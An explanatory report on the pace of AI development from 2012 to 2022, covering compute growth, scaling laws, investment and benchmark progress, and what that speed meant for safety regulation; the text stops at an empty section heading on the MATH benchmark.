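# The speed of AI development and deployment before 2023, and its safety risks

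## What happened in AI between 2012 and the end of 2022?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in a board game. Between 2012 and the end of 2022, one method, the artificial neural network, displaced most of its rivals. In 2012 its best-known success was sorting photographs into categories. Ten years later OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a program that held conversations, wrote essays and corrected computer code, and it soon had tens of millions of users. People still disagree about whether AI moved too fast for safety research and law to respond, and whether companies put systems to use before anyone knew how they would fail.

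### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A photograph enters as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by some of the parameters and adds up the products. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces an answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the answer is from the right one, uses calculus to work out which way each parameter should move to reduce the error, and moves them all a little. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

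Developers don't write the rules a neural network uses to tell a leopard from a jaguar, and they can't simply read those rules off its trained parameters. They find out what the network does mainly by trying it. This takes time, which is a large part of why speed matters for safety.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a network. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) estimates that training its larger translation model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight graphics chips (GPUs) completed in three and a half days. A person doing one sum a second would need about 730 billion years to do the same number.

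Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark called HumanEval, made up of 164 programming problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes the tests for its problem, about eight on average. The team wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store their work, and GitHub already contained solutions to many older problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each when only one had to succeed. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rules, such as the number of attempts allowed.

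### The decade in order

| Date | System and developer | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | Won the main image-recognition contest and turned the field towards neural networks |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, DeepMind (Google) | Beat one of the world's best players at Go |
| June 2017 | Transformer, Google | A network design that made training on text much faster |
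| June 2018 | GPT, OpenAI | The first in the series of models that led to ChatGPT |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Wrote coherent paragraphs; OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | Took on new tasks after seeing a few examples |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2, DeepMind | Predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as well as laboratory methods |
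| June–July 2021 | Copilot, GitHub, and Codex, OpenAI | Brought a language model into programmers' daily work |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI | Used human ratings to make a language model follow instructions |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2, OpenAI | Made convincing pictures from a written description |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI and partners | Did similar work on a home computer, with parameters that anyone could download |
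| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Gave the public a capable language model free of charge |

AlexNet was a neural network entered in an annual contest in which programs had to name what a photograph showed. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million parameters, and they trained it on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. On test images from the contest's 2010 edition, its five best guesses included the right label about 81% of the time, considerably better than any earlier system. Researchers had built simple neural networks in the 1950s and had worked out how to train layered ones by the 1980s. By 2012 they also had a very large stock of labelled pictures, and video-game chips that could do the arithmetic quickly.

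AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, brought the method to a much wider public. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a holder of 18 world Go titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making AlphaGo's best-known move, the 37th of the second game. The result surprised even the program's developers, who also wrote that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

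The same post mentions that Google already used deep neural networks to recognise images and speech and to rank search results. Machine translation was by then a market, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) included a chart of the number of independent services. Video sites and social networks used trained models to choose what each person saw next, and carmakers sold driver-assistance features that detected lane markings and other vehicles in camera images. Most people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks had been using AI for years, often without having chosen to. These earlier uses accounted for much of the good and harm that AI had done by 2022.

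#### From translation to text

The transformer began as a better way to translate. Earlier networks for text, called recurrent networks, worked through a sentence one word at a time and could not start on the tenth word until they had finished the ninth. That left chips built for parallel work standing idle. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the word-by-word chain and relied on an operation called attention, which relates every word to every other word at once:

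Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key lists, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. In "the bottle fell off the shelf and it broke", the network can learn to give "bottle" a large weight when it computes the new representation of "it". The number of sequential steps in a layer no longer depends on the length of the sentence. The amount of calculation in attention grows with the square of that length, but this was a worthwhile trade-off for ordinary sentences at the time.

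A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the passage and predicting again. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained to predict the next word from all the previous words in a passage, using 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. OpenAI attributed the model's other abilities to the many accidental demonstrations on the web. Some pages contain a sentence followed by its French translation, others a question followed by its answer, and a model that predicts such pages well has learned some translation and some facts. GPT-2's results were uneven. About half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

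GPT-3 was the same idea on a far larger scale, with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could do a task without further training. They gave it a description of the task, sometimes with worked examples (usually 10 to 100). On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure matched the best specially trained systems working under the same conditions. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension, and on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

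The ability to learn from examples in the prompt was mostly absent in GPT-2, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a bigger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue. If they were right, a company could plan on further progress by paying for bigger models and more data.

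#### Proteins, code and pictures

AI also advanced outside language. Protein structure prediction is probably the decade's clearest case of fast progress on a problem that nearly everyone wanted solved. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a laboratory may need months or years to establish one shape. In CASP14, a blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångström along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had served on the assessment team, called it "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The work earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper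 of DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

Codex shows how quickly AI research was turning into products. Chen and colleagues built it by fine-tuning GPT models, which means training them further on narrower material, in this case 159 gigabytes of Python code. GPT-3 had solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval. By the time the paper came out, a relative of Codex was already running inside Copilot, GitHub's tool for suggesting code to programmers as they type.

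Image generators, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022. Both learned from captioned pictures. During training, a computer adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict what to remove. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description, until an image remains.

#### Training on human preferences

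A model trained only to predict text may not do what its user asks. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this by fine-tuning its models on human feedback, first for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model by trial and error so that its replies scored well with the reward model.

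ChatGPT was visibly better than InstructGPT. When asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT answered as if it had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. The training procedure made ChatGPT pleasant enough for a mass public, but it rewards replies that trainers like, and its final stage has no independent source of truth to check them against. OpenAI acknowledged this at the launch, warning that ChatGPT still had what became its best-known fault, sometimes writing "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that it was long-winded partly because trainers preferred longer replies.

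### Two meanings of "acceleration"

When people say that AI accelerated over these years, some mean that it grew exponentially. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every d months reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. It grows by a larger amount each month, but its growth rate and doubling time stay constant. Others mean that the growth rate itself rose, so that each doubling took less time than the last.

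It is easy to mistake steady growth for a rising growth rate. In round figures, GPT had 0.1 billion parameters in June 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. The first step added 1.4 billion parameters and the second more than 173 billion, which looks like a runaway process. In doublings, though, the first step comes to 3.9 in eight months and the second to 6.9 in fifteen, or one doubling every two months or so in both cases. The growth was extremely fast, but its rate barely changed. (Three models from one company say little about the field as a whole, and a hundred times the parameters does not mean a hundred times the ability.)

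Whether the doubling time is constant or falling affects how well governments can plan safety rules. Suppose a government needs two years to write a rule. If the thing it wants to regulate doubles every six months, it will be sixteen times larger when the rule is finished, and officials can plan for that. If the doubling time is falling, officials who rely on past growth will guess too low, and by a wider margin each time.

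### Why the end of 2022 is a sensible cut

ChatGPT changed public attention to AI more than it changed the technology. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI presented the launch as a free research preview. OpenAI's staff did not foresee how quickly it would gain users. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool at the company in which the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president reported a million within five days. Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) dates the AI boom from the launch.

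This period ends with 2022 because of the boom that followed ChatGPT. From 2023 on, investors, rival companies and legislators were all reacting to ChatGPT, and it becomes hard to tell whether the technology was driving their decisions or their decisions were driving the technology. In the decade before, developers and governments made their choices while most of the public paid little attention, so it is easier to judge whether they kept up with the technology. The cutoff is still a convention. Someone interested mainly in faked pictures might stop at August 2022, and a historian of the research might prefer the publication of GPT-3.

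Some evidence from early 2023 also bears on this period. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, the next model in the series, on 14 March 2023, but had trained it in 2022. In December 2022, the company therefore already had an unreleased system considerably stronger than ChatGPT. Judging the speed of AI development only by the products available at the end of 2022 would underestimate it.

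## What made progress so fast?

After 2012, developers put more computation, more training data, better network designs and more money into AI systems. These inputs are easier to measure than the systems' abilities, because one multiplication is the same amount of work in any year. Of the four, researchers have counted computation most carefully, and it grew fastest.

### Compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how much compute it took to train 123 milestone systems from 1952 onwards. A system qualified if it had advanced the state of the art and was notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. When a developer had not published the compute figure, they counted the operations in the network or multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time. They expect most of their estimates to be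 right within a factor of two. They plotted compute on a logarithmic scale against publication date, fitted straight lines, and calculated the doubling times from the slopes.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, excluding the largest | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3 times |
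| Late 2015 to 2022, the largest | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3 times |

Until 2010, compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Around 2010, AI accelerated in the stricter sense that the growth rate itself rose. These data contain no good evidence of a second acceleration before 2022.

The last row of the table looks odd because compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for the rest. According to Sevilla and colleagues, a few large companies abruptly raised their budgets, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. Their models used 10 to 100 times more compute than expected from the existing trend, and growth from that higher starting point was slower. The team suggest several possible reasons for the slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of spreading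 one model over many chips, and limits on budgets. They are not confident that the largest models form a separate group. They first picked these models out by eye and chose a statistical threshold afterwards, although other thresholds gave similar doubling times, between 10 and 12 months.

#### A worked example

Two well-known models are enough for a rough check. Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word, in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. Running the network on one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore

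C ≈ 6 × N × D

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counted about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, so GPT-3 took about 670,000 times as much compute. That is 19.4 doublings in the 92 months between September 2012 and May 2020, or about one every 4.8 months.

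#### Why OpenAI's estimate was 3.4 months

OpenAI's post became the standard reference, and it gave a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months. The largest system it covered was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, published in October 2017. OpenAI estimated that compute increased 300,000 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. GPT-3 came out two and a half years later and needed only about twice the compute that OpenAI's estimate implies for AlphaGo Zero, so using GPT-3 as the end point adds nearly a month and a half to the doubling time.

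The choice of period explains most of the disagreement. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 systems, where OpenAI had used about 15. A reader commenting on *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, the team's online version of this analysis, pointed out how much the result depended on two Go programs. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times the compute of any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master and held the record until August 2021. One of the researchers replied that he was sympathetic to treating both as exceptions.

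The evidence supports a doubling time of about six months for the field as a whole but nothing more precise, so small differences between these estimates mean little. Outside the largest models, the team's doubling time is 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after it, yet 5.7 months for the whole period. Both halves appear to have grown faster than the whole, which can happen when lines are fitted to widely scattered points. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same research, also reports a ten-billion-fold increase since 2010. Over twelve years that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, faster than the five to six months in the same summary, probably because it compares small systems from 2010 with the very largest from 2022.

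#### Where the extra compute came from

The steady improvement in chips known as Moore's law accounts for a small part of the growth in compute. At that pace, compute would have risen about sevenfold over the period in which OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI attributed the rest partly to chips designed for the arithmetic AI uses, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once, and to employers willing to pay for them.

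Krizhevsky and his colleagues had trained AlexNet on two gaming chips in under a week. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips, and adding more brought little benefit because researchers did not know how to divide the work efficiently. They then learned to process much larger batches of examples at once, and manufacturers improved the connections between chips. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, on 4,480 chips, with each copy of the model spread across 280 of them.

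### Algorithms

Developers also learned to get the same result from less computation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took image-recognition networks published after AlexNet, trained each one from scratch, and recorded how many operations its training took before its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time, the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. By 2019, the most efficient network, Google's EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The efficiency of the best available method had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times better over the same seven years.

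EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Hernandez and Brown credit these gains to several inventions, but could not say exactly how much each contributed. One was batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. Another was residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it and rejoin the calculation further on. Designers also left out connections that contributed little, and used automated searches to find better layouts.

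Gains in compute and in algorithms multiply. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018, compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and each operation became 25 times more productive, so "effective compute" grew 7.5 million-fold. Compute accounted for 18.2 of the doublings and algorithms for 4.6, about a fifth of the total. If compute doubles every 5.7 months and algorithmic efficiency every 16, effective compute doubles every 4.2 months.

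#### Why the estimates differ so much

In a single paper, Hernandez and Brown found that the time for efficiency to double ranged from 25 days to 17 months. In machine translation, the transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, a doubling every six months. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its own program to the same standard two months later with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown warn against directly comparing a laboratory repeating its own recent work with a whole field improving on a well-known older result.

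The measured gain also depends heavily on the system chosen as the starting point. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made a minor change to how the size of the corrections shrank during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

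The method also can measure progress only after somebody has achieved the result for the first time. AlexNet did something no earlier program could do, and nobody tested how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. The amount might be enormous. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this missing part is larger than the part they measured, and that it could amount to a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more. If they are right, the one-fifth share for algorithms is too low. They say they don't know whether better hardware or better algorithms contributed more. The 44-fold figure is solid evidence about one task at one level of accuracy, but it is little more than a guess at the general rate of algorithmic progress.

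### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss. The model gives each token in a test passage a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible because people do not write entirely predictably. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

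Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when only the number of parameters limits the model

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when only the amount of data does

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050, when only compute does and the developer divides it in the best way

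(The last constant is converted into FLOP from a larger unit.) The network's design had surprisingly little effect on the results. Networks with the same number of parameters but very different ratios of depth to width had losses within a few percent of each other.

The exponents are small, so it takes a large increase in scale to get a small improvement. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89. A model with a loss of 2 would improve to 1.78, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from about 14% to 17%. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰ times as much compute, about a million times. The law predicts steeply diminishing returns, but it was exciting because the loss kept falling over a very wide range of compute, with no sign of stopping.

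#### How to divide a fixed budget

Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. They advised training a very large model and stopping well before it had learned all it could. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss with less text. This explains a result that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out looks strange at first, given that the formulas above give data the larger exponent.

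Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. The team, from DeepMind, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size of the model at each. The loss fell and then rose again as the models got bigger, so every budget had a best size. They also fitted a formula to all their results:

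L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data.

To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and set its derivative to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

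At the compute-optimal point, a 1% increase in parameters would reduce the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in tokens. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that B ≈ 2.85A and α ≈ 0.35 give about 20 tokens per parameter. The exponents were close to equal in the experiments, so N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget C.

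The two recommendations move apart as budgets grow:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan and colleagues: parameters | Kaplan and colleagues: tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues: parameters | Hoffmann and colleagues: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

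By the newer rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens of text. Instead, it trained a model more than three times that size on less than a third of that data. Other companies did the same. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but their developers trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

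Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test and was cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their rule and the earlier one mainly to the learning rate, which sets how large each correction to the parameters is and which developers usually reduce during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Many of their models were also very small. The evidence for the newer rule is strong, though at full scale it rests on one comparison between two models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams have also found that parameters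 and tokens should grow at about the same rate, but that the best ratio between them depends on the quality of the text.

The new rule was itself an algorithmic improvement, since it gave a better model for the same compute. From a common starting point, the older rule leads to a model 1.7 times the size that the newer one recommends after a tenfold increase in compute, and nearly five times the size after a thousandfold increase. The saving is therefore small in a small experiment and large at the frontier. A single figure for the gain in efficiency would be misleading, which is another reason why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree.

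#### Why predictable returns justified large budgets

Companies can normally afford to train a very large model only once, so they can't test several designs at full size. Scaling laws let them train a series of small models cheaply, fit a curve to the results and estimate the large model's loss before paying for it. Otherwise, a company considering a run a hundred times bigger than its last would have had to guess whether the extra spending would improve the model at all. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 190 times less than Chinchilla. From experiments like these, they predicted that the best model for Gopher's budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

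Predictability also made it easier to raise money, because investors will accept diminishing returns if they know the returns in advance and think the product is valuable enough. In the year Kaplan and colleagues published their paper, many of them built GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in their experiments. A company that expected its rivals to have read the paper also had a reason to move early.

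A scaling law, however, predicts a model's loss, not the abilities that customers pay for. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model could do. This matters for safety as well as for business, because a developer could forecast the next model's average error much better than it could forecast the model's new abilities, including dangerous ones.

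Kaplan and colleagues also estimated the point at which their formulas had to fail. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss that so little data could support. They placed this point at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and progress did not stop. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest this was because the conflict between the predictions came from adding text too slowly, and nearly disappears if data grows as fast as parameters. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would then need about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as GPT-3.

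### Money

Investment grew quickly too, but much more slowly than compute. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. According to the 2023 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, private investment in 2022 was 18 times that of 2013, even though it had fallen 26.7% from 2021. An 18-fold rise over nine years means that investment doubled about every 26 months, compared with about every six months for training compute.

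Some of the gap closed because computing became cheaper. The rest must have closed because a few companies spent a growing share of their money on a few very large training runs. Total investment is a loose measure of research spending, because it also pays for salaries, marketing and many companies that never train a large model. Private investment fell in 2022, for example, but Google trained PaLM and OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year. By then, progress at the frontier depended less on overall investor confidence than on the budgets of a handful of large technology companies.

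Sevilla and colleagues collected outside estimates of the cost of single training runs: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million in 2019 for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These estimates are rough, because GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero used broadly similar amounts of compute, and chips improved between 2017 and 2020 but did not become seven times cheaper to use. The figures also exclude the cost of staff and of experiments before the final run. Still, they show that many large companies could have afforded to train the most advanced language model of 2020.

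OpenAI was a small organisation without a rich parent company, so it partnered with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI received $500 million as credit for Microsoft's cloud computing service. At GPT-3's estimated price, that would have paid for more than 100 training runs of the same size. Sevilla and colleagues point out that if the credit had to cover all of OpenAI's experiments, the company could not have kept multiplying the size of its runs for long without more credit.

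Spending on frontier AI also made older abilities cheaper, because better chips, algorithms and use of hardware all reduce the cost of reaching the same result. Hernandez and Brown describe a public contest to train an image classifier to about 93% accuracy at the lowest price. The first entry cost $2,323, and in less than a year the best entry cost $12.60. A company that paid millions of dollars for a new ability could therefore expect to have it to itself for only a short time.

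### Did cost stop the trend?

Several people argued before 2023 that growth in compute would soon become unaffordable. Carey (2018) argued this in an article for the forecasting project AI Impacts, within two months of OpenAI's post. Another AI Impacts article, which cited him, predicted that the trend would meet physical and financial limits within the decade. In 2021, Lyzhov argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the trend had already ended. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings.

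The most detailed version came from Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It extended the 3.4-month doubling trend and found that, if computing prices stayed the same, one training run would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States by June 2026. If prices halved every two years, it would still do so by May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

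This part of Lohn and Musser's argument was right, and it was very unlikely to be wrong. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, even a tenfold error in estimating the supply of chips shifts the date by only a year. Lohn and Musser also saw that the trend might already have slowed, since GPT-3 used less compute than the trend predicted. OpenAI was less accurate in 2018, when it thought the trend could well continue for several more years. The trend ended almost immediately.

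But Lohn and Musser wrote that buying more compute had been a primary driver of AI research for nearly a decade, and that "this trend is likely to break soon." They expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on large increases in compute, and advised governments to put talent ahead of computing resources. They estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which they called "GPT-4", would cost about $200 million. OpenAI trained the real GPT-4 that same year, although it did not publish the model's size.

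Compute kept growing. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for frontier models grew four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months. OpenAI's figure implied much faster growth, at elevenfold a year. Over five years, Epoch's rate multiplies compute by between 1,000 and 3,000, while OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling would multiply it by 200,000. Epoch's rate is about the same as the one Sevilla and colleagues had found for most systems between 2010 and 2022, and roughly twice their annual rate for the largest models.

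The critics had shown that one unusually steep trend in compute could not continue. This did not mean that rapid growth in compute was nearly over, though many readers could reasonably have thought so. Compute that doubles every six months also becomes unaffordable eventually, but considerably later, and the date depends on how much companies will pay. Lohn and Musser thought $2 billion for a single model "a very high sticker price", though one a government could afford. A government that delayed its safety rules after 2022 because it relied on cost to slow AI down would have expected the slowdown years too early.

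## How fast did the systems improve, and who expected it?

Companies paid for ever larger training runs because they expected better systems, and benchmarks are the main record of how much the systems improved. Four sets of tests cover most of the decade. ImageNet is the photograph-labelling contest that AlexNet won in 2012. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test understanding of short English texts, MMLU tests knowledge of school, university and professional subjects, and MATH consists of mathematics competition problems.

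### Four benchmarks and their scores

| Benchmark | Human estimate | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (error rate, lower is better) | 5.1% | 28.2% (2010), 25.8% (2011), 16.4% (2012), 11.7% (2013), 6.7% (2014), 3.57% (2015), 2.25% (2017) |
| GLUE | 87.1 | 66.5 (before GPT and BERT), 80.2 (BERT), 88.4 (July 2019) |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | 90.3 (by early 2021) |
| MMLU | 89.8% | 48.9% (September 2020), 60.0% (December 2021), 67.6% (March 2022), 86.4% (March 2023) |
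| MATH | 40% to 90% | 6.9% (March 2021), 50.3% (June 2022) |

The ImageNet figures are the error rates of each year's winner, with five guesses allowed per picture. According to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than that of the 2011 winner. Without AlexNet, a neural network, the winning result would not have improved that year. Most entrants switched to similar networks in 2013.

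The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, who had practised on similar pictures and could see example photographs of every category. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong. People erred mainly by confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, or by not realising that a category existed. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) claimed the first published result better than 5.1%, but added that this did not mean machines recognised objects better than people in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, which won the 2015 contest. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017.

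GLUE averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, described how quickly systems improved on it. OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8, and Google's BERT, another transformer trained on large amounts of text, scored 80.2. By early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's launch, the best system had passed the estimate for non-expert people. The team had released a successor, SuperGLUE, that May. To choose its eight tasks, they tested candidates on people and on a BERT-based system, and dropped those too hard for untrained people or too easy for the machine. By the time *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* came out, Microsoft's DeBERTa had beaten the human average on SuperGLUE.

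*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test meant to be harder for models than earlier benchmarks. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many taken from practice papers for real exams. Guessing gives 25%, and online workers without special knowledge got 34.5%. The paper's estimate for experts, 89.8%, is based partly on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile and partly on educated guesses. GPT-3 got 43.9%, with results ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions, got 48.9%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for DeepMind's Gopher, and three months later Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.6% for Chinchilla. GPT-4 came close to the expert estimate a year after that.

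#### How MATH went from 7% to 50%

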